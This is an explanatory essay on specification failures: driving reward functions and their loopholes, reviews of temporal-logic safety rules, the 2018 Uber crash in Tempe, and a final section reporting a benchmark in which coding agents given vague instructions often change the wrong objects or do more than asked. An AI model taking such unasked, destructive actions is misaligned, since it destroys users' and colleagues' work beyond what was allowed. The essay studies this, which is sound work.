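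Booth and colleagues attribute such errors mainly to participants judging how good each situation was without considering how the points would add up. They found that 83% of participants reasoned this way at least once. The same mistake could explain why a reward function that gives 600 points a second subtracts only 100 for a crash.

They also tested whether participants had overfitted their rewards by choosing ones that worked with their own set-up but not more generally. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easiest arrangement, 15 (68%) had earlier tried one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

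A separate experiment with 5,196 rewards suggests that this is a general problem. Changing only the discount factor, which sets how much later reward counts, from 0.99 per step to 0.8 produced a ranking of the rewards almost unrelated to the original one (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

The form listed all four combinations, so nobody in this study could omit an attribute, and the errors were all in the numbers. The study covers one artificial task, so its percentages may not apply to driving, but a real driving reward has more terms and no agreed measure of success to check it against.

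### Driving rewards since the audit

Reward functions for self-driving cars are still typically weighted sums, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which warns that extra terms make tuning harder. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, criticizes researchers for still relying on poorly designed rewards and testing only a few variants.

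Some newer reward functions have corrected part of what the audit criticised. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) rewards the car only for the percentage of its route that it completes. Less serious faults, such as speeding, reduce the reward while they last, and a collision ends the drive. With this reward and far more training data, the car scored 64 on a CARLA benchmark, 42 points more than a car trained with the older Roach method.

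The Roach reward also had a loophole. It gave the car points for driving at the right speed, which at a red light is zero. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so some cars learned to sit through the green and collect more points at the next red. The new reward limits the total for a route to 100 points, so cars gain nothing by waiting.

However, the new reward fails the parking check. A car that crashes loses only 1 point plus the points for the rest of the route, so a car that crashes halfway scores about 49, while a parked car scores about 0. Crashing is worse than parking only in the first 1% of the route. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty small so that early in training the car does not lose points for starting to drive, the objection the audit had tried to answer. They also designed the reward to match the benchmark's score, which multiplies route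 completion by a factor for each infraction. That score can't fall below zero, so it has the same fault.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a car 1 point for reaching its goal, subtracts 0.75 for a collision, and lets it drive on afterwards. A car that hits another vehicle once and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, again more than it would get for staying parked.

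Another approach is to randomize the weights. To create varied traffic, Sisask's *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives each simulated car its own random weights for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and uncomfortable acceleration. The car's network receives most of these weights as inputs, so one network can learn both cautious and reckless driving. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out that the designer still has to search for a good range of weights.

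The same paper compared a simple reward, covering only the goal, collisions and leaving the road, with one that added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. Cars trained with either reward rarely caused collisions among cars like themselves, but they did badly in traffic that followed a standard rule-based driving model. A better reward alone may therefore not be enough.

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) arranges driving objectives in a hierarchy instead of adding them together, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) also proposes ordering them. If safety ranks strictly above progress, no amount of progress can compensate for a crash. But a car that followed this ranking strictly would never leave its parking space, because every trip carries some risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

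### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in designing reward functions. In a typical system, the model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions in code. The system trains an agent on each, picks the best agent and asks the model to improve that agent's reward function.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write reward functions for a racing game. They analysed 200 rewards from the main version of their system, in which a person commented on the best agent after each round. All 200 had terms for collisions, staying on the track and making progress. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of whether a model includes rules that nobody mentions, because the prompt had asked for agents that obey motorsport rules and show good sportsmanship.

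The resulting agents were less consistent. To pass, an agent could spend no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five agents trained with an expert-written reward. All ten final agents passed with human comments, but only three passed when a language model wrote the comments. In a simpler version that kept the human comments but tried only one reward per round, eight out of ten passed, so the human comments seem to have contributed more than trying extra rewards.

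Ma and colleagues identify the weights as a weak point. Adjusting the weights could make nearly all the rewards closely match a good one, even those that had produced poor agents. When they retrained agents on two of the adjusted rewards, one agent improved, while the other gained places in the race but had more collisions, so closely matching a good reward did not always produce a good agent.

They also tried to screen out bad rewards before training, using a measure from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). The measure turns the audit's ranking check into a score from −1 to 1 for how well a reward's ranking of drives agrees with somebody's preferences. The score predicted good agents reliably only after about 100 comparisons, but each run had collected at most 40. The comparisons also came from an AI model, though it agreed with human experts almost as often as the experts agreed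 with one another.

All these systems need some way to decide which agent is best. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that Eureka, one of the best-known, can refine a reward but can't define good performance for itself. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), which applies the idea to driving, uses the car's task completion rate. If that rate doesn't account for passenger comfort, for example, a reward that also omits it can rank first in every round.

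*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows that a newer model does not remove this difficulty. It compares several such systems on simulated robots, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. One robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's reward, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 N, over 20 times the 140 N limit for clamping a hand. The benchmark's reward includes terms for contact force, so the high score points to a misstatement in the benchmark rather than an omission.

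Two of the paper's authors also watched 257 clips and rated whether the robot had done its task and, for most clips, whether it had done so in the way they expected. Of the 75 clips they rated largely successful, 11 looked very unnatural. Two raters from the same team are a small sample, and none of the tasks involved driving. Video also doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing, and more raters would not fix that. On the assistive tasks, which included scratching, the raters' judgements of success agreed only weakly with the benchmark's measurements. A person or model that judges agents from video could therefore approve a robot that hurts its patient.

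## Can people tell whether a written safety rule is right?

Video clips of a robot show only the faults that occur in them. A reviewer who reads the robot's rules could in principle catch a fault before the robot moves, which would make hand-written constraints much less risky. This is one attraction of temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time. A computer can check such rules, and many researchers also describe them as easy for people to interpret.

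### Rules about time

Linear temporal logic treats a run of the robot as a sequence of moments. It adds four main operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→):

| Operator | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G, always | G ¬broken | The plate is never broken |
| F, eventually | F clean | The plate is clean at some moment |
| X, next | X stopped | The robot is at rest at the next moment |
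| U, until | ¬A U B | The robot reaches region B at some moment, and is outside region A at every moment before that |

The last formula is the usual translation of "always stay outside region A until you reach B". It requires the robot to reach B eventually, so waiting outside A forever breaks the rule, and it allows the robot to enter A once it has reached B. The English leaves both points open. Someone who sees the word "always" and writes (G ¬A) U B gets a different rule, under which a robot that starts outside B must never enter A, even after reaching B.

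Signal temporal logic, a version common in robotics, adds measurements and time limits. If d is the distance to the nearest person in metres, G₍₀,₃₀₎(d > 1) requires the robot to stay more than a metre from everyone between steps 0 and 30.

### Mistakes in single formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how well people translate between English and linear temporal logic. They began after hearing a talk on robot planning in which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to the logic. When students in an applied logic course turned English sentences into formulas, they got 47% wrong. Researchers who already knew the logic got 28% wrong. Both groups did better at explaining formulas in English, where students got 23–24% wrong and researchers got 15% wrong.

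The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always", which can disable a safety rule completely. Suppose a designer wants the robot to hold a plate level whenever it carries one. The correct formula is G(carrying → level), where G means "always". Without the G, the formula applies only to the first moment, so a robot that starts with an empty gripper satisfies it even if it later tips every plate it carries.

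Students also misread "until". Many thought that x U y could hold even if y never happened, and some thought that x had to stop when y began. English encourages the second reading, as *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with two robots. One won't leave its dock until its battery is full, and may well stay there afterwards. The other keeps its motor on until it reaches its destination, and presumably switches it off on arrival. The formula x U y fits only the first robot.

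Experts make fewer of these errors, but they still make them. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues gave similar questions to people attending a research symposium on a variant of the logic, and 34% of the formulas the attendees wrote were wrong.

### Judging a set of constraints

A safety reviewer has to translate the constraints and also judge whether every way of obeying them is acceptable. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this judgment with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work with formal logic. Each participant judged 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue agent had to fetch a flag and bring it home without going near stationary red players. For each case, participants saw a map and a set of constraints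 in signal temporal logic, then chose one of three answers: every path that obeys the constraints wins, some such path loses, or no path can obey them all.

On average, they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would give 33%. But half the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who approved them all without reading them would have scored about 50%.

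Siu and colleagues showed the constraints as raw formulas, as indented English with every symbol spelled out, and as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. The difficulty therefore can't have come only from unfamiliar symbols.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28). The 13 who knew the field were very confident, and equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Education mattered in the main analysis but did not correlate significantly with accuracy in a simpler follow-up test.

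The most worrying result for safety is that participants were biased towards approval. More often than not, they judged a specification valid, even when it allowed the blue agent to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning path and stop when they find it.

### A missing clause

A small game of the same kind shows why that is dangerous. The agent starts at home in the bottom left corner of a grid. The flag is six squares to the right, in the bottom row, and a red player stands halfway between them. The agent loses if it comes within one square of the red player, including diagonally. Someone writes three constraints:

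- Reach the flag within 15 steps.
- Get home within 15 steps of reaching the flag.
- Stay more than one square away from the red player until reaching the flag.

Each of these constraints is sensible, and the agent can win by going round the red player in both directions, which takes 10 steps each way. But it can also go round on the way out and come straight back in 6 steps, which takes it into the red player. None of the constraints forbids this, because the third one stops applying once the agent reaches the flag. The missing clause is G(flag → (¬near U home)), which requires the agent to stay clear of the red player until it gets home.

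To find the gap in the constraints, a reviewer has to look for a path that obeys them and still loses. A reviewer who looks only for a winning path will find one and approve the constraints. An agent trained to finish quickly would find the losing path, because it saves four steps.

### Drawing the paths

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people do this search. In their version of the game, 55 participants only had to decide whether a specification was valid or invalid. Two groups had to draw three winning paths before calling a specification valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the constraints.

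The drawing groups scored 66% and 67%, and a control group that drew nothing scored 62%. Guessing would give 50%. The differences between the groups were not significant, although the drawing groups spent about twice as long on the task. One participant found a good strategy, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to get caught and check whether the rules would stop it.

The approval bias did not clearly recur, since accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. But people who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They seem to have understood the constraints well enough to follow them, but missed that a path could obey them and still lose.

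Both experiments were small, used a toy task and included many people who had never seen temporal logic. Professional reviewers would know their robot, take more time and have more at stake than a few dollars. But the game was easier than real life in one respect, because participants knew exactly what counted as losing. Someone who reviews the rules for a household robot must first work out which outcomes to prevent, such as broken plates.

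### The same bias among programmers

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in more familiar work. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. The researchers asked 86 Python programmers whether assertions written by a language model correctly described what short functions should return. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. More experienced programmers did no better.

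Review of this quality would only modestly reduce the share of wrong rules. Reviewers who perform like these programmers would approve 74% of the correct rules and 51% of the wrong ones. If 20% of the rules were wrong before the review, about 15% of the approved rules would still be wrong.

English explanations did not help overall. When an explanation left out part of the assertion, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with none.

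However, an assertion counted as "incorrect" only if it would reject some correct result. One that failed to check something still counted as correct, and the programmers rated completeness separately. Those ratings correlated at only 0.18 with the share of bugs the assertion could detect. The 49% figure therefore applies to misstatements, but the weak correlation suggests that people aren't good at seeing omissions either.

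### Translation by language models

If people write formulas badly, a machine could write them instead. Large language models are now the most common way to translate English into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026).

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested five models on 5,900 pairs of English sentences and formulas, some of them very complicated. A translation counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 68–69%, and GPT-5.5 scored 63–67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. On instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, Opus scored 48%. Newer models may do better, and many household rules would be simpler than these formulas.

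The system could build a controller for 97% of the correctly translated robot instructions that it supported, and every controller obeyed its formula. Enforcement was largely solved in this setting, so a robot that misbehaved would most likely be obeying the wrong rule. To prevent this, the system uses fixed templates to turn each formula back into English and asks the user to confirm it. Bayat and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much this check helps. The experiments with English text and explanations give some reason to doubt that the check will catch most errors.

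Automatic checks miss many errors too. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator, 86% of whose formulas passed three such checks: they were grammatical, some behaviour could satisfy them, and they were not trivially true. Only 28% had the intended meaning. The faulty plate rule, carrying → level, would pass all three. So would the constraints in the flag game, because they don't contradict one another.

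Giving a model more context can introduce new errors. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that when language models wrote specifications for programs containing mistakes, the specifications were more often wrong because of the faulty program than simply too weak.

### Choosing between examples

A computer could find the losing path in the flag game at once if someone gave it a formula for winning. But anyone who had that formula could have put it in the specification. Hurley and colleagues used winning as a stand-in for intentions that are harder to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". A person still has to judge those, and the researchers suggest that software could help by showing reviewers edge cases.

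In a tool built by Prasad and colleagues, a language model proposes several formulas for an English sentence, and the software finds a run on which two of them disagree. The user only says whether that run is acceptable, and the software discards the formulas that disagree with the user's answer. If no formula survives, the tool reports this. In a study of people with essentially no knowledge of the logic, participants made a median of 8 to 13 judgements, depending on the problem.

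*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) searches a much larger set, which can include millions of formulas. In its example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. A looser formula requires only that a delivery follows every pickup, so it allows the robot to pick up two objects and then make one delivery. The program shows this run to the user, who rejects it. With one hint in English, the program found the right rule after 16 questions, and without the hint it needed 20. It also identified all 36 rules in the main tests when it compared every remaining candidate. These tests used a simulated user that always answered correctly, so real users might do worse.

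This approach seems more promising than asking people to read formulas. In the flag game, if software compared the three constraints with a version that also covered the return trip, it would show the reviewer a path where the agent walks into the red player. Any reviewer who knew the rules of the game would reject that path, and wouldn't have to think of it themselves.

Other recent work aims to make the logic itself easier to understand. *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (2026) presents a tool that shows why a rule holds or fails, and *Tempus fugit* (2026) presents a computer game that teaches players to read formulas. How well people learn from the game has not yet been studied.

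None of these methods can show the user what the software does not represent. Roy and Huang's program builds its formulas and runs from a fixed list of facts, such as "pickup" and "deliver". If "plate broken" is not on the list, a run in which the robot breaks a plate looks the same as one in which it doesn't, and the user has no reason to object. Shah and colleagues' algorithm could also learn only about features that someone had already listed. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, teach a robot to recognise from images whether it is breaking readable rules such as "do not point a knife at a human", but they assume that experts have already supplied the rules. A full simulation of the kitchen would give the user a better chance of noticing a broken plate that nobody had listed, if the simulated plates can break.

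## The 2018 Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving system. An employee, whom Uber called the vehicle operator, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system had a category for pedestrians, but it could not assign them the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It also followed explicit limits on braking, which made the collision worse.

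### From detection to impact

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling just under the speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The radar first detected her when she was about 350 feet (107 m) away.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
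| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
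| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency for the first time. The car had already slowed slightly because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

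### Goals and lost history

The system predicted an object's path in three steps. It first classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then assigned a goal typical of that class. For a vehicle in a lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. Finally, it combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to generate possible paths. If one of these crossed the car's path, the system changed the car's planned motion.

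The system assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk or to an object classed as "other". It treated an "other" object as an obstacle only if the object was already directly in the car's way. It also discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. It could not calculate speed or direction from a single position, so after most of the changes in the table it predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was.

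The system also mispredicted her path when it kept her history. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, it classed her as a bicycle throughout and predicted that she would travel along the next lane. That was the usual goal for a bicycle, but she was pushing one across the road.

The best-known statement about the crash is that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". It appears in the NTSB's final report and, almost word for word, in the agency's earlier *Vehicle Automation Report*. Some news coverage went further. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) made only the narrower claim in its title.

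The detailed description in the NTSB's final report includes an exception. If the system continually classified someone as a pedestrian, it might predict from their observed speed that they would cross midblock. This exception didn't apply to Herzberg because the system never classified her as a pedestrian. In the passage containing the quoted sentence, the NTSB attributes that failure to the missing crosswalk, but its description of how classification worked includes no such rule. Elsewhere, the NTSB says only that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system.

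Uber also knew about jaywalkers. It trained its operators to deal with them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Arizona law requires pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk to give way, but it also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road. So the norm was well known and written into law, but the software left it out, and Uber relied on the operator to make up for the omission.

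Adding "do not hit pedestrians" to the software would not have fixed this, because such a rule can only take effect once the system predicts a collision, and it did not predict one until 1.2 seconds before impact.

### Limits that prevented braking

Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s², or to change its deceleration by more than 5 m/s³ (that is, by 5 m/s² every second). Three rules then applied:

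- For one second, the system suppressed braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression.
- If the hazard remained and braking within both limits could still prevent a collision, the system braked as hard as the limits allowed.
- If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard merely to soften the impact.

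In Tempe, suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the alert sounded. IEEE Spectrum reported that the system alerted the operator when suppression began, but according to the NTSB, it did not.

Uber said it had introduced action suppression because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The concern was fair. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB doesn't say whether unnecessary braking caused any of these. The NTSB accepts that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in a system under development. But it objects that Uber removed layers of protection by combining the delay with a design that didn't brake just to soften an impact.

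This rough estimate of how much the rules mattered is based on the speeds in the table and is not the NTSB's. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22.3 m from the point of impact. If it had started braking then, with its deceleration rising from zero by 5 m/s² every second, its speed after t seconds would have been 19.3 − 2.5t² and the distance covered 19.3t − 0.83t³. It would have reached Herzberg after about 1.24 seconds at 15.5 m/s, or roughly 35 mph.

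If the vehicle could have braked at 7 m/s² immediately, its impact speed would have been √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds, never above 7 m/s² | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened (no emergency braking) | 39 mph |
| Deceleration rises by at most 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| Deceleration rises by at most 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| No limit on how fast deceleration rises | About 17 mph |

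The energy of a collision depends on the square of the speed, so braking within the 5 m/s³ limit would have removed about a fifth of it. Braking without that limit would have removed about four fifths and given Herzberg another 0.4 seconds to walk clear. Real brakes take a moment to respond, so the impact speeds would have been somewhat higher.

The limit of 7 m/s² was less important than it sounds, because the car would never have reached it. At 5 m/s³, the deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to rise to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left. Removing only the one-second delay would have done little more than make the alert come a second earlier, because the third rule still prohibited hard braking.

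The same limits would probably have done no harm if the system had predicted sooner that Herzberg would enter the car's path. By the same kind of calculation, the car could have stopped within both limits if it had started braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that moment, the system had been tracking her for more than three seconds, but it was predicting that she would travel along the next lane, so it lost the time that gentle braking needed.

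The braking limits were misstated because they suited ordinary driving but also applied when someone was about to be hit. Unlike the small crash penalties in the driving rewards, they applied whatever the consequences. They were as easy to audit as a torque limit, which can prevent damage to a motor. The car would have passed the audit, even though braking harder than the limits allowed might have saved Herzberg's life.

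The car also had Volvo's standard emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. However, when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

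### Learned and hand-designed parts

The NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms and does not say which parts of Uber's system were learned. The classifier probably was, since engineers normally train software to recognise objects from examples. Its switching between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" looks like the behaviour of a trained classifier given an unusual input, in this case a person walking a bicycle at night.

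Engineers appear to have designed by hand how the system responded to each label. The NTSB describes the missing goal, the discarded history, the one-second delay and the braking limits as features of the design, and Uber said the delay was deliberate. If this reading is right, a mistake by a learned component set off the failure, but hand-written rules turned uncertainty about what Herzberg was into a confident prediction that she would not be in the way. A more cautious rule could have used the same classifier and responded to any object that had been moving towards the car's lane for several seconds, whatever its label.

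### The operator and the company

The NTSB instead found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

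There is strong evidence that the operator was distracted. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

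Uber banned operators from using phones at the wheel and could fire those who did. The ban was correct as written, so this part of the failure was in enforcement. Every test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews caught 18 operators using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of this operator before the crash.

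About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. A second person might have noticed the phone or seen Herzberg. The company had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

The software's design still matters even though the operator was distracted. Uber had assigned her the emergencies that the software would not brake for. The NTSB itself says that people are consistently very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. A plan that depends on someone watching a car drive correctly for hours, then reacting within a second or two, is weak even with a conscientious operator. The NTSB expects unfinished systems to fail at times, and its emphasis makes sense for deciding how companies should test them, but it is less helpful for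 explaining why a car that had detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact did not brake.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, it had changed most of the rules described above:

- The system could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
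- It kept an object's tracking history when the classification changed.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked hard even if this would only soften the impact.
- The limit on changes in deceleration rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, with Uber's radars moved to another frequency.

Uber also put two people in each car again, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department.

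In a simulation of the crash, Uber's newer software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted her path, and started braking with more than 4 seconds left. Uber ran this test itself. The software also had other improvements, so the test doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression. That suggests the suppression was no longer needed, but only at speeds up to 25 mph. The crash happened at 39 mph, where unnecessary hard braking would be more dangerous.

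### Older surveys of control-system failures

One crash can't show how common such faults are. Surveys of other engineered systems suggest that faulty specifications often cause failures, although the surveys use different counting methods.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed incidents involving industrial control systems in *Out of control* (2003). The analysis covered 34 incidents, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, and inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them, or about 15. Changes made after the system entered service caused 20%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, and installation 6%. The sample is small, and the analysis dates from the first edition in 1995. "Inadequate" could cover both missing requirements and wrong ones.

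*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) separates the two better. The study covered 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo, all found during testing. Nearly half of the errors in recognising what the software was required to do involved a missing requirement.

Faults in conditions or limits were also dangerous. Nearly all of them came from using the wrong value, and 73% were safety-related. This fits the Tempe crash, where both kinds of fault occurred together, although Uber chose its braking limits deliberately, while the spacecraft errors may have been simple mistakes.

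A newer NASA survey (2023) of 55 serious software failures in aerospace attributes 40% of the errors to absent code. This category includes missing requirements, missing capabilities and situations nobody had anticipated, so it covers more than forgotten rules.

Lutz and Mikulski's *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* found much lower shares. It covered all 326 software problems reported during tests of the Mars Exploration Rovers and 189 critical problems on seven spacecraft already in flight. New or misunderstood requirements played a part in 65 of the rover problems (20%) and 25 of the in-flight problems (13%). Without the cases where staff had merely misunderstood the software, the counts fall to 38 (12%) and 18 (10%). Lutz's earlier figure of "nearly half" is higher partly because it excluded errors that had nothing to do with understanding requirements.

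In 7 of those 18 cases in flight, engineers handled the new requirement by giving operations staff a new procedure instead of changing the software. Lutz and Mikulski note that this avoids the danger of altering critical code, but warn that staff may not follow the procedure every time. Uber took the same risk when it left emergency braking to its operators.

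## Software agents given incomplete instructions

Uber kept a person behind the wheel, but software agents built on language models often delete files and change live systems without anyone approving each step. Their instructions may be only a sentence or two of ordinary English.

Such an agent works in a loop. The language model reads the user's request and proposes a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. A program around the model, called the harness, runs the command and returns the output. The model reads the output and proposes another command, repeating this until it stops and reports back to the user. A harness can prompt the user to approve each command, but users can usually switch this off.

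Suppose a programmer tells an agent to "delete the old one", meaning an abandoned branch of a software project (a branch is a separate line of work on the code). The agent finds three branches that look old. The programmer expects it to delete only one, leave colleagues' branches alone, and not destroy the only copy of anyone's work. The instruction contains none of these limits, which would apply to almost any job in the project. Git, the program that manages the branches, normally refuses to delete one with unmerged changes, but the agent can use an option that forces the deletion.

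### Vague intent, vague targets and signs of danger

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on instructions like this one. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, covers 69 kinds of task in running software systems, such as deleting a branch, undoing a release or silencing an alert. For each task they produced 32 versions of the instruction, 2,208 in all, by varying three things:

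- the intent, in four levels from a full statement of the action to wording that leaves it unclear whether the user wants it done now
- the target, in four levels from the exact name of one object to phrases like "the old one" that fit several
- the reach of possible damage, in two levels, with the action affecting either a contained system or a shared or live one

Only the wording changed between versions, while the files, tools and correct action stayed the same. After each run, a program checked whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required. Ji and colleagues count either as overstepping. They tested five combinations of harness and model with all confirmations switched off.

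| Harness and model | Overstepped, share of all runs | Overstepped, share of runs in which the agent acted | Asked the user, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

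The paper's abstract gives a range of 55.8–67.8% "of runs", but that range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, it is 27.0–46.3%. The distinction affects how the agents compare. Once they act, DeepSeek-v4 and Claude Code overstep equally often, but DeepSeek-v4 acts in 83% of runs and Claude Code in about half, so DeepSeek-v4 does far more damage overall. (The paper also has a column for runs that achieved nothing, which brings each total to over 115%, so that column must contain an error. The other figures are consistent with one another.)

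The target mattered most. The next table gives the share of acted runs in which the agent did the right thing and nothing more.

| What varied | Clearest or safest version | Vaguest or most dangerous version |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Intent | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| Reach of damage | 42.4% | 43.0% |

Some of the drop to 8.6% is built into the test. If several objects fit the description equally well and only the user knows which one is meant, even a skilled agent can't reliably find it. It is more telling that the agents usually tried anyway. They acted in 59.5% of runs when the instruction was vaguest, compared with 70.9% when it named the target.

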